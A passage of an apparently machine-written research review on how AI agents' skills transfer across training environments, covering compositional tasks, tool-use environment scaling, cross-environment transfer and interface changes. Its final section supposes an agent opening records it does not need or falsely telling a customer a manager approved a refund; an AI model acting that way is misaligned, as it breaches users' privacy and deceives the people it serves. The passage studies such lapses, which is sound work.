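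*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) offers some support for the view that reinforcement learning mostly develops abilities a model already has. Models first learned to solve arithmetic problems of two to five steps by working forwards, by working backwards, or by a random mixture of the two. They were then trained with reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps. The models that knew one method levelled off at about 50 or 60 percent accuracy, while the model that knew both exceeded 95 percent by learning which method suited which problem. None of the single-method models discovered the other method during this further training.

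### Combinations that a shortcut can solve

A task may appear to combine skills without requiring the model to combine them. Flipping a grid top to bottom and then left to right has the same effect as rotating it by 180 degrees, which a model can learn as a single operation. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* calls such a task reducible. A task can also be ambiguous. If all the grids shown to the model are symmetric, it can't determine whether the program includes a flip.

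The study gave models 450 single-function examples and 100 two-function examples, and measured how many new two-function tasks they solved within 64 attempts. The models solved 18.3 percent when the two-function examples needed both functions and the grids made this clear, and 33.6 percent when there were 250 such examples. With 100 examples, they solved 6.9 percent when the programs needed both functions but the grids were not chosen to show it, and less than 1 percent when a single function could replace the two.

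However, practice with two-function tasks helped the models little with three-function tasks. After 250 two-function examples, they solved 2.2 percent of the three-function tasks. Xu and colleagues found much more transfer between pairs and triples of mathematics problems, and prior knowledge may again partly explain the difference.

A smaller experiment with questions about Wikipedia articles showed an effect in the same direction. Models trained on questions that needed two passages scored 0.791 on similar questions, compared with 0.752 for models trained on questions that only appeared to need two, and 0.733 for models trained on single-passage questions.

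Environment builders could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a refund task is meant to teach an agent to combine a purchase date with a returns policy, but the order record has a field that states whether the item is refundable. The agent can earn the full reward by reading that field, and a thousand such tasks would give it little practice at combining the two sources.

### Letting the harness do part of the combining

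All of these experiments rely on the model to keep track of the whole task. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) moves some of that work into the harness. It mainly studies the Recursive Language Model, a harness that stores a long input outside the model. The model writes code that divides the input into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh model call and combines the answers. Each call therefore receives a short, familiar task even when the full task is new. In He and colleagues' terms, this could keep the coverage factor close to the number of steps.

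The researchers trained models on short inputs and tested them on inputs 2 to 64 times as long. With this harness, performance on the long inputs closely followed performance in training. A model that read everything itself often did better on the short inputs but improved less on the long ones. Skills also carried over between subjects when the same way of dividing the work suited both, for example from sorting questions by type to identifying spam.

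Transfer was much weaker when the new tasks needed a different division of work. On eight harder benchmarks, training on the short tasks raised the average score of the stronger of two models only from 46.1 to 48.5. Training on examples designed for those benchmarks raised it to 58.5, but the researchers had to know the kinds of task in advance to create those examples.

A long history can make a model less likely to complete tasks it usually solves. Zhang and colleagues selected 87 tasks that their trained model solved 97.5 percent of the time and linked them into random chains of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. At the same success rate, the model would have completed about 90 percent of the chains, but it completed only 55.2 percent, even with two attempts at each task. The 97.5 percent is probably a little too high because the researchers chose tasks on which the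 model had succeeded, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

After learning to solve one task and then pass the rest of the chain to a fresh copy of itself, the model completed 77.5 percent of the chains. Telling it to do this without training had lowered the figure to 47.2 percent. The original model solved only 57.7 percent of the individual tasks, and after the same training its share of completed chains fell from 19.3 to 9.9 percent.

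## Does adding training environments improve performance with unfamiliar tools?

Puzzles with lists and grids can show whether a model combines skills, but people want agents that work with shops, calendars and databases. Several research groups have therefore trained agents in suites of environments of different sizes and tested them with tools from outside those suites. Larger suites usually improve performance with these tools, which would not happen if agents could handle only the contexts they had practised. The gains tend to shrink as the suite grows.

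### Training on 64 simulated apps

The most systematic of these experiments comes from Apple. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 64 simulated apps in eight categories, including shopping, music and finance. Each app consists of a database and functions that the agent can use as tools to read or change it. A shopping app might have functions to search for products, read reviews and place an order. The apps have 10,472 functions in total, with a median of 144 per app.

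The language model also wrote 458,752 tasks. Each has an instruction such as "buy a red mug", a starting database, a program that checks the result and a sample solution. The researchers kept a task only if the check failed at the start and passed after the sample solution had run. They could vary four quantities:

- **A**, the number of apps.
- **T**, the number of task instructions per app.
- **S**, the number of different starting databases for each instruction.
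- **D**, the amount of data in each starting database. At D = 1 it holds little more than the task needs, and higher values add irrelevant records, such as similar orders.

The total number of tasks is N = A × T × S.

The researchers trained 849 models, in four sizes from 2 billion to 27 billion weights, to imitate a stronger model. The stronger model attempted each task up to four times, and the smaller models learned to imitate its first successful attempt. The researchers chose this method because reinforcement learning on every mixture of tasks would have cost too much.

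They compared the mixtures on AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps and 457 functions, and on four new apps from their own generator. On each test, a score of 0 means no improvement over the model before this training, and 1 means the best result any of the models achieved. The figures below are averages of the two scores.

### More apps or more tasks per app?

With a small number of tasks, it was better to concentrate them in a few apps. Eight apps gave the best results for totals of 64 to 512 tasks, while 64 apps were clearly best from 4,096 tasks upwards. The result for 64 tasks means little, because every app had at least eight tasks and eight apps were therefore the only option. Even 1,024 tasks per app involved only about half of a typical app's functions, so the reversal at larger totals did not happen because the tasks in eight apps had run out of new functions to cover.

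The best number of starting databases per instruction similarly rose with the number of tasks. One was best up to about 512 tasks, two from there to 4,096, and four beyond that. With enough tasks, the models therefore learned more from repeating an instruction such as "buy a red mug" in a different account than from a new instruction. Irrelevant data also helped most when there were many tasks.

Szot and colleagues then fitted one formula to all these results:

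P = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν

Here P is the predicted score, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The other symbols are constants, fitted separately for each model size. The first factor is a ceiling that depends on the variety of apps and data. The second factor approaches 1 as the number of tasks per app grows, so it determines how quickly P approaches that ceiling.

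For the model with 9 billion weights, the constants are c₀ = −0.25, c₁ = 0.236, b₀ = −0.41, b₁ = 0.495 and ν = 1.46. With S = 1 and D = 2, the formula gives these scores, each written as the ceiling times the progress towards it:

| Total tasks | 8 apps | 64 apps |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.667 × 0.897 = 0.60 | 0.802 × 0.651 = 0.52 |
| 4,096 | 0.667 × 0.975 = 0.65 | 0.802 × 0.897 = 0.72 |

Spreading 512 tasks across 64 apps leaves only eight tasks per app, and the model trained on them is still far below its ceiling. The model trained on eight apps has almost reached its ceiling at 4,096 tasks, so more tasks in those apps would improve it very little.

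Adding apps also brings diminishing returns. Going from 8 apps to 16 raises the ceiling by 0.050, from 16 to 32 by 0.045, and from 32 to 64 by 0.040, though each doubling requires twice as many new apps as the one before.

The researchers tested the formula by fitting it without the quarter of training runs that used the most computation, then using it to predict those runs' scores. Some of the excluded runs used 16 times as much computation as any run in the fit. The average error was 0.0285, compared with 0.1706 for a formula that used only the total number of tasks. The simpler formula doesn't account for the number of apps, so it predicts the same score whether 4,096 tasks come from eight apps or 64.

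This is good evidence that variety matters, but it doesn't show that new tools in particular raise the ceiling, because the formula multiplies A, S and D together and so treats doubling the apps as equivalent to doubling the starting databases. The evidence for new tools comes from the direct comparison of 8 and 64 apps, in which S and D stayed the same. When the researchers repeated this comparison on a different collection of synthetic tasks, more apps again became worthwhile only with more tasks. However, they tested the full formula on only one generator's data, and one of the two tests came from that generator.

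### Results on other benchmarks

The table shows the percentage of tasks that the smaller and larger models completed on three outside benchmarks. The AppWorld results are for its harder set of tasks. BFCL is the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and ASTRA-Bench tests assistants that work with a user's personal data. The two middle columns are for training mixtures of 32,768 tasks each. The narrower mixture has 32 apps with 1,024 instructions each, while the more varied mixture has 64 apps with 128 instructions each, four databases per instruction and more irrelevant data.

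| Test and model size | Before training | Narrower mixture | More varied mixture | All the data, four passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, 4 billion | 14.7 | 38.4 | 45.0 | 66.4 |
| AppWorld, 27 billion | 61.5 | 73.8 | 74.1 | 81.5 |
| BFCL, 4 billion | 27.3 | 44.9 | 48.8 | 51.1 |
| BFCL, 27 billion | 54.4 | 59.6 | 61.5 | 65.0 |
| ASTRA-Bench, 4 billion | 57.4 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 74.2 |
| ASTRA-Bench, 27 billion | 80.2 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 82.3 |

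The larger model gained much less from variety. Its AppWorld score was only 0.3 percentage points higher with the more varied mixture than with the narrower one. On ASTRA-Bench, both mixtures left it slightly worse than before training, and the full data improved it by just 2.1 points. A larger model may already know much of what it would learn from these apps. It may also gain less from imitation because it is closer in ability to the model it imitates. Either way, results from small models probably overstate how much a suite of this kind would help the most capable agents.

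Part of the improvement may also come from learning the test procedure rather than from getting better at using unfamiliar tools. In both training and the tests, the agent got the same opening prompt, listed the available apps, looked up each tool's documentation and then wrote code that called the tools. Both mixtures taught this procedure, so it can't explain the differences between them.

Having a lot of data was not enough on its own to improve performance. The researchers also trained models on a public NVIDIA collection of about 335,000 simulated tool-use sessions, roughly ten times as many as in either mixture. Those models did worse than before training in five of eight comparisons.

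### Tasks that need several apps

Every training task used a single app, but some test tasks in AppWorld require an agent to combine information from several apps, for example by finding an amount in a message and then paying it in a payment app. Performance on AppWorld still improved greatly, as the counter-claim predicts.

Szot and colleagues did not report separate scores for single-app and multi-app tasks, so the improvement could have come mainly from the simpler, single-app tasks. The training tasks also already combined skills within each app, and successful attempts used a median of eight different tools. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the finding by He and colleagues that their models failed when they had practised only single operations.

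The training method matters too. The models learned by imitating successful attempts, so they had an example of a workable action at every step. Abedsoltan and colleagues' networks also needed step-by-step examples to generalize well, so the formula might not hold for agents trained with reinforcement learning.

In *ScaleEnv*, Tu, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning alone in 16 domains, such as job seeking and pet care, with about 50 tools each. They tested the models on VitaBench, which covers deliveries, services in shops and travel bookings, and reports results separately for tasks that span these domains. A model with 32 billion weights completed 5.3 percent of the cross-domain tasks before training and 10.8 percent afterwards, compared with 31.3 percent of the delivery tasks and 34.5 percent of the shop tasks. Practice in separate domains therefore helped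 with tasks that combined new ones, but the model still failed most of those tasks.

### Other suites

Tu and colleagues also trained models on 2, 4, 8 and 16 domains, keeping the total at 1,024 tasks so that extra tasks couldn't explain any improvement. Performance rose with each increase in domains, both on VitaBench and on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies. It had not fully levelled off at 16 domains.

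In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger suite of 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. Their models first learned to imitate successful attempts and then trained by reinforcement learning. They used four tests to compare models trained with 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments. The average score rose from 18.4 to 38.5 percent, with the steepest increases between 10 and 500 environments and smaller ones after that.

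The average combines very different results from the four tests. The web search score rose from 7 to 47 percent, which accounts for half of the total gain. Another test used the database tasks from a benchmark called MCP-Mark, and the finished 8-billion-weight model had gained more on those tasks than in any other area of the benchmark. On MCP-Mark's browser tasks, that model scored 4 percent, the same as before training.

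The steps in the experiment also became smaller in relative terms. Going from 10 environments to 100 multiplies the suite by ten, while going from 500 to 1,000 only doubles it. If every doubling added the same number of points, going from 10 to 100 would add more than three times as many points as going from 500 to 1,000. The later gains could therefore look small even if the gain per doubling had not fallen.

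*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence of diminishing returns. Performance improved more when the number of training environments rose from 50 to 75 than when it rose from 75 to 85. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would have been 40 percent of the first even if each added environment had been equally useful.

Two further studies suggest that performance can improve unevenly as environments are added. *ToolVerse* (2026) reports scores on τ²-Bench of 27.3 percent after training on 100 environments, 27.6 percent after 200, 32.1 percent after 300 and 32.4 percent after 422. A study that stopped at 200 would have suggested that adding environments doesn't help. In *ToolSpace* (2026), the largest gain on a banking test, from 19.6 to 34.0, came only when the suite of environments reached its full size. These jumps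 could be due to chance differences between training runs, or to later environments that taught something the test required.

The table gives the size of each suite and one of its main results. Unless stated otherwise, changes are measured against the model before training, so they reflect the whole training method and not just the number of environments.

| Study | Suite size | Training | Test | Change in score |
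|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szot and colleagues | 64 apps, 10,472 functions | Imitation | AppWorld, harder tasks, 9 billion weights | 26.4% to 77.0% |
| Tu and colleagues | 16 domains, about 50 tools each | Reinforcement learning | τ²-Bench, 8 billion weights | 30.1% to 38.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | 85 environments, 842 tools | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | BFCL multi-turn, 8 billion weights | 41.3% to 49.0% |
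| *ToolVerse* | 422 environments, 4,438 tools | Reinforcement learning | τ²-Bench, 8 billion weights | 27.3% with 100 environments, 32.4% with 422 |
| Dong and colleagues | 1,978 environments, 19,822 tools | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Average of four tests | 18.4% to 38.5% |

Some suites are larger still. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports gains of 4.3 and 7.1 points on two benchmarks after reinforcement learning in about 4,000 environments that a language model simulates. But the number of environments is a poor measure of a suite's size, because researchers count different things as one environment. Dong and colleagues' suite has 31 times as many environments as Szot and colleagues' suite has apps, but fewer than twice as many tools.

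A larger suite of environments also doesn't guarantee a better agent. Xu and colleagues compared their model with one from *Agent World Model*, a project that generated 1,000 environments. By their count, that model had trained on 526 environments and theirs on 85. Across four benchmarks, the version of their model with 8 billion weights averaged 33.4 percent. The *Agent World Model* one averaged 28.7 percent, slightly below the 29.2 percent of the model both had started from. The training methods differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that the additional environments hurt performance.

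### Why do the gains shrink?

One explanation is that new environments increasingly repeat what the agent has already learned. A food delivery app and a bookshop both let the agent search a list, choose an item, check an address and place an order. Once the agent has learned this pattern from a few apps, training on another similar app teaches it little. Xu and colleagues suggest this happened in their suite, where later environments may have had overlapping tools or tasks.

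A small experiment by Tu and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained models on two different sets of four domains. The first set included wedding planning and telemedicine, the second included parcel delivery and pet care, and both included job seeking. The average score on VitaBench rose from 9.8 to 13.8 percent with the first set and to 13.3 percent with the second. Their main model of the same size, trained on all 16 domains, averaged 15.0 percent. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from things a model can learn from almost any small set of domains. This supports the counter-claim, because it would mean that there are far fewer reusable patterns than apps.

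The other explanation is that the benchmarks are narrow in the same ways as the suites. Most consist of simulated services with documented tools, clear instructions and a result that a program can check. An agent's scores could level off once it mastered that kind of task, even though it still had much to learn about real use. Szot and colleagues acknowledge that their apps include few long documents and no user who can answer questions, and they chose benchmarks in which conversation with a user is not the main difficulty. Another shared limitation, which *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, is that researchers who vary the environments often keep the same harness throughout.

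A later version of *ScaleEnv* includes an example of how a benchmark, in this case τ²-Bench, can hide such a gap. Simia, a model trained on conversations that the user always ended, did well on τ²-Bench, scoring 52.9 percent on the shop tasks. On VitaBench, where the agent has to decide when to finish, Simia kept repeating its answers. It scored between 0 and 2.3 percent there, even though its base model had reached 18.3 percent on deliveries.

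*Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) also suggests that high benchmark scores can depend on simple task structure. The study added more dependencies between steps to the environments of three existing benchmarks. Scores fell in all 18 model-benchmark comparisons, and on one benchmark the share of tasks Claude Opus 5 completed fell from 86.7 percent to 28.6 percent. But longer and harder tasks would lower any agent's score, so the drop doesn't prove that the original benchmarks left out an important kind of task.

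Both explanations could be true. A simpler possibility is that a small model reaches the limit of what it can learn, regardless of which environments it is trained in.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could train a series of models on larger and larger suites, with the total number of tasks fixed, and give every model two kinds of test. One would be the usual benchmarks. The other would come from people who had not seen the suite, preferably based on recorded use, with different harnesses, interruptions and tasks that span several services. Suppose that scores on the usual benchmarks level off. What happens on the independent test would then indicate why:

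| Independent test | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Scores keep rising | The later environments teach useful things that the usual benchmarks don't measure |
| Scores level off close to those on the usual benchmarks | The later environments repeat familiar patterns, and those patterns are enough for the wider test |
| Scores level off far below those on the usual benchmarks | The later environments repeat familiar patterns, and both the suite and the usual benchmarks lack patterns that the wider test requires |

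The second result would support the counter-claim, and the third would support the view that training doesn't determine how agents behave in much of their real use. The comparison would be fair only if people found the two tests about equally difficult.

The last two rows don't rule out a limit in the model itself. Researchers could test for this by replacing the newest environments in the suite with the same number that differ more from the earlier ones. If scores started rising again, repetition would have been the obstacle. If they didn't, and a larger model improved on the same suite, the small model's capacity would be the more likely cause.

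This requires a way to measure how different two environments are. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, propose comparing what an agent would experience in each. For environments E and E′, their distance is

d(E, E′) = max over π of D(P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′)),

where π is a way of acting, z is the record of everything the agent observes, does and receives as feedback over a fixed number of steps, and D measures the difference between two probability distributions. If no way of acting reveals a difference, the distance is zero and the two environments are the same to the agent, even if their code is different.

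The definition identifies exact duplicates but misses repeated patterns. It would count two shops with the same rules and different product names as different, since the agent reads different text in each. A more useful measure would be how much training in one environment improves performance in another before the agent has practised there. The two shops would then count as nearly the same.

*EnvHarness* (2026) gives some reason to expect that the choice of environments matters. It describes a coding agent that extracts written skills from the environments it works in and looks them up later. With the same number of environments, the agent solved 52.1 percent of test problems after using unmodified benchmark environments and 50.4 percent after using automatically generated ones. It solved more than in either case after using environments aimed at its current weaknesses. The model's weights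 stayed fixed in this experiment, so it is not yet known whether targeted environments would also improve performance that has levelled off in ordinary training.

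## Which changes of environment undo what an agent has learned?

An agent that has learned to handle refunds in one shop may later face a new customer, a new returns policy or a returns tool that works differently. Each is a new context, but some may be harder than others. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the measure of distance between environments described above, distinguish three things developers can add to training: more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and new rules.

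The rules are whatever determines how an environment responds to the agent. In symbols, they fix

K(o′, y | h, a),

the probability that the agent next observes o′ and receives feedback y, after a history h and an action a. A refund request with a different deadline is a new task, but it leaves K unchanged. If the returns tool starts to require a ticket number instead of an order number, a call that used to work now produces an error, so K is different and the rules are new.

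Zhang and colleagues argue that if an agent will have to adapt to changing rules, practice on more tasks cannot replace practice with new rules. They accept that more tasks may be enough when the rules stay the same. Their paper is a position paper, so the evidence has to come from other people's experiments.

### Harder tasks under the same rules

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents by reinforcement learning in five text environments: shopping online (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items as in the game Minecraft (TextCraft), doing household chores (ALFWorld), and moving around a grid of rooms (BabyAI). The agents used Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion or 7 billion weights.

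The researchers first divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved them. The table gives that model's scores on the hard tasks. The last column shows the gain from training on easy tasks as a share of the gain from training on hard ones.

| Environment | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks | Share of the gain |
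|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |

In three of the five environments, training on easy tasks was almost as useful as training on hard ones, even for passing the hard tests. This is good evidence that agents can handle new and more difficult tasks when the rules stay the same. It doesn't isolate the effect of task length, because a task can be hard without being long.

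### Environments with different rules

The same researchers then tested each agent in the four environments it had not trained in. The environments differ in background knowledge, observations and available actions. The table shows how much the larger model's score changed, in points out of 100.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
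| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

Scores rose in 15 of the 20 unfamiliar pairings, but usually not by much. The average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere. For the smaller model, the figures were 50.7 and 3.3.

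The largest transfer, from SearchQA to WebShop, seems to come from a shared skill. The untrained model typed the whole shopping instruction into the search bar and got irrelevant products. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details and extracted what it needed from the results. But training on WebShop did little to improve performance on SearchQA, so an agent can need the same skill in two environments and learn it well in only one.

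The largest loss occurred when the agent trained in BabyAI moved to WebShop, where its score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, but WebShop does not. Xi and colleagues conclude from the agent's transcripts that it had come to depend on the list. If so, training in BabyAI rewarded a habit that was harmless there but lowered the agent's score in WebShop, as expected from the combinatorial argument.

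The smaller model also trained in BabyAI with the same lists, but its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. The missing list may therefore be only part of the cause. Retraining the larger model in a version of BabyAI without the list would test its effect directly.

### Does later training erase earlier skills?

Developers can also train an agent in one environment after another. Xi and colleagues tried this with the larger model on all 20 ordered pairs of environments. On average, training in the second environment lowered the score in the first by only 2 points. The largest drop was 9.3 points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA.

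Training in the new environment also reversed most of the loss in the BabyAI case. The agent that had fallen to 10.3 points in WebShop reached 83.6 after training there, close to the 86.5 of an agent trained only in WebShop. It could still learn the task despite its earlier training. This is reassuring if developers can build the new environment, but it doesn't help with contexts that no suite includes.

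The order of training affected performance in environments that neither stage included. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, while one trained in the opposite order scored 25.0. Ending with BabyAI also hurt other agents' performance in WebShop, where the score was 38.3 after training in TextCraft alone and 23.0 after training in TextCraft and then BabyAI.

### Which training environments do least harm elsewhere?

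In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found a less favourable pattern. They used four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid). A Llama model with 8 billion weights first learned from example attempts in all of them except Sokoban. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning in one environment and tested it in the other three. Its success rate fell in all 12 combinations of training and test environment.

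These results may differ from Xi and colleagues' because the models had different amounts of practice beforehand. A model that has already practised in most of the test environments has more skill to lose, while an ordinary model can still gain general habits such as writing valid actions. This is a guess, because the two studies also used different models and environments that only partly overlapped.

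Some training environments did less damage than others. The last column of the table shows the average change in success rate across the other three environments.

| Trained in | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Change elsewhere, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

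Liu and colleagues propose that an agent keeps more of its other abilities when its training environment provides more information in each observation and requires harder planning. SciWorld and Sokoban are fairly high on both, WebShop requires less planning, and ALFWorld provides less information. Training in a more realistic environment did not always transfer better. The model succeeded in 13 percent of SciWorld tasks after training on Sokoban's abstract grid, but in 10 percent after training on ALFWorld, whose household chores resemble SciWorld's laboratory tasks.

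Four environments are too few to establish this, and the researchers call the evidence indicative. The measure of planning is also rough. It counts every failed attempt as 50 steps, so it reflects how often the model failed as well as how far ahead it had to plan.

They tested the first property more directly by adding irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training attempts. In ALFWorld, for example, the agent might read that the wall is painted blue. The tasks, actions and rewards stayed the same. Success rates in unfamiliar environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in one. Agents trained in WebShop with the extra text had a success rate of 25.8 percent in ALFWorld, compared with 17.0 percent for those trained without it. The extra text had little effect on what agents learned in the training environment.

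This suggests that an agent learns more transferable habits when it has to pick out what matters. However, the added text made observations both longer and more varied, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. Szot and colleagues similarly found that irrelevant records improved training in simulated apps.

### Earlier training and step-by-step reasoning

Learning from example attempts before reinforcement learning protected the abilities that the examples covered. When Liu and colleagues trained a model in Sokoban without this step, its WebShop success rate fell from 34.4 to 15.0 percent. When the model first learned from examples that included WebShop, the rate fell only from 38.3 to 34.0 percent.

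Fine-tuning on examples before reinforcement learning made abilities outside those examples more fragile. The examples contained no Sokoban, and the fine-tuned model's Sokoban success rate fell from 14.1 to 9.0 percent after reinforcement learning in WebShop, while the rate of the model without fine-tuning barely changed. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't solve the coverage problem, because developers still have to choose which environments the examples come from.

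Letting the model reason in writing before each action also made a large difference in some cases. After training in ALFWorld, the prepared model succeeded in 30.5 percent of WebShop tasks with reasoning and 1.0 percent without it. After training in Sokoban, the model without reasoning improved more in Sokoban itself, by 60.7 points compared with 35.7 for the model with reasoning, but did worse in all three other environments. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can master one environment through shallow rules that fail elsewhere, and that having to reason makes this less likely.

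Exceptions included models trained in WebShop that did better in Sokoban without reasoning. The researchers switched reasoning off in both training and testing, so some of the drop may reflect the difficulty of doing an unfamiliar task without reasoning, whatever the model had learned.

### New subjects with familiar tool calls

Training in a single environment can transfer much better than these results suggest. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion weights, on 1,000 tasks in their simulated computer parts shop. Its pass rate rose from 25.4 to 36.8 percent on 150 new tasks from the same shop, and from 68.7 to 76.1 percent on the shop tasks in τ²-Bench.

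It also rose from 18.8 to 25.6 percent on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks that use 604 tools in 32 applications. These tasks include grading assignments and managing servers, which have little to do with customer support. The model solved 19 tasks in all three test runs, up from 10.

The gain on Toolathlon was about 60 percent of the gain in the shop, while in Xi and colleagues' study the average gain in other environments was about 8 percent of the gain in the training environment. One possible reason for the difference is that the shop and the benchmarks cover different subjects, but in both the agent reads a tool's description, fills in its inputs and uses the result. Moving from a grid of rooms to an online shop changes how the agent works as well as the subject. A much larger model may also more easily learn habits that carry over.

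Mehta and colleagues credit the shop's varied tasks, expert scoring and realistic workflows, but they didn't train a model in a simpler version of the shop for comparison. They also work for Surge AI, which makes such environments.

### The same task through a different interface

Sometimes a trivial change to an environment lowers an agent's performance more than a new subject does. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions in 16 environments but kept the tasks and the actions' effects and descriptions the same. In WebShop, an agent trained to imitate successful attempts scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with meaningless symbols.

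Renaming can reverse the benefit of training. In ALFWorld, imitation training raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 50.5 to 55 with the original names. The same training lowered its score from 49 to 44 when synonyms replaced those names, and from 45 to 36 when symbols did. The model had learned something about household tasks, but the training had tied that knowledge to particular words.

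The effect of renaming varied widely. In a database environment, it made no difference to the agent whose performance had collapsed in WebShop. Models without this imitation training were usually stable, although GPT-5-mini's score in WebShop fell from 36.2 to 1.3 when symbols replaced the names. Gu and colleagues studied only imitation learning, so their results don't show how fragile agents trained with reinforcement learning are.

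*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* compared imitation learning and reinforcement learning on one small model and found that both agents performed worse when tools, requests or results changed. The agent trained by imitation kept relying on familiar names and sequences. The agent trained by reinforcement learning relied more on what tools did, but was poor at recognizing tasks it could not complete with the tools available.

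The harness is also part of the interface. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a bare agent's score from −3.07 to 5.80, but the improvement did not automatically carry over when the agent later received a memory or reasoning module.

Training with several interfaces seems to reduce this problem. In *WEFT*, Mao, He and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks and tools fixed and varied how the agent received each task. In one version it got the full instructions at the start, and in the other a simulated user revealed one request at a time. Training on the second version alone gave worse results, but training on a mixture of the two raised the average score on three benchmarks by 3.2 points over training on the first alone.

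Adding attempts from two more harnesses raised the average by another 9.7 points. On Toolathlon, the score rose from 32.4 to 46.0 percent, even though the benchmark used its own harness. But Mao and colleagues don't state that they kept the amount of training data fixed, so some of the gain may come from additional examples. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) offers separate evidence that this weakness can be corrected. Training an agent to behave consistently across interfaces made it more robust to interface changes it had not practised.

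### A rough ranking

The table orders the changes by how well learning survived them. The studies used different models and tests, so the order is approximate.

| Change | What happened to the benefit of training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks under the same rules | 64 to 94 percent of it remained | Xi and colleagues |
| New subjects and tools, with a similar way of calling tools | About 60 percent of it remained on one benchmark | Mehta and colleagues |
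| New actions, observations and feedback | Small gains on average in one study, losses in the other | Xi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues |
| New names for familiar actions, after imitation | Anything from no loss to a worse score than before training | Gu and colleagues |

The ranking partly supports each side of the dispute. Many of the combinations in the coding assistant example may differ only in ways that agents handle well, such as a new task under familiar rules. But a single changed name can make an agent fail in a context that looks almost identical to a training environment. Counting the combinations does not show how many are of each kind.

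These experiments provide little evidence about several factors in the original argument. Mao and colleagues varied the simulated user's personality and how explicit the requests were, but did not measure how well an agent copes with an unfamiliar kind of user. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers built over 100,000 environments from code repositories in 12 languages. Its benchmarks compare whole models, so they don't separate the effect of a new codebase from other differences between the models.

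Horizons were short, with at most 20 turns in Xi and colleagues' tests and 50 steps in Liu and colleagues' planning measure. The puzzle experiments on skill composition tested longer sequences, but not in realistic work. None of the transfer experiments here measured the effect of making an agent switch between several unrelated goals.

Simultaneous changes have also received little attention. *AgriManager* (2026), a benchmark for agricultural management, points out that earlier studies mostly varied one or two parts of the interface or focused on tool-calling agents. It changes observations, actions and rewards separately and together.

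Suppose that a new user, a new codebase and a longer task each reduce an agent's success rate by a tenth. If the effects are independent, all three together should leave about 73 percent (0.9³) of the original rate. If the measured rate is close to that, developers could predict performance in many combinations from tests of single changes. But if the agent keeps only 30 percent of its original rate, the combination itself is causing failures that testing each factor separately would miss.

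## Does good conduct carry over to contexts that training did not include?

The transfer experiments above measured whether agents completed their tasks. Conduct may carry over less well, because a training suite scores the task in every environment but tests restraint in only a few. If 20 of 2,000 environments penalize an agent for opening records it does not need, the agent may learn to hold back only in situations that resemble those 20.

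Agents also get less warning of lapses in conduct than of failures of competence. An agent that gives an unfamiliar tool the wrong input usually gets an error message and can try again. But if it reads a stranger's address, or tells a customer that a manager approved a refund when nobody did, the tools return their normal output, and no error message prompts it to correct itself.

### The coin at the end of the level

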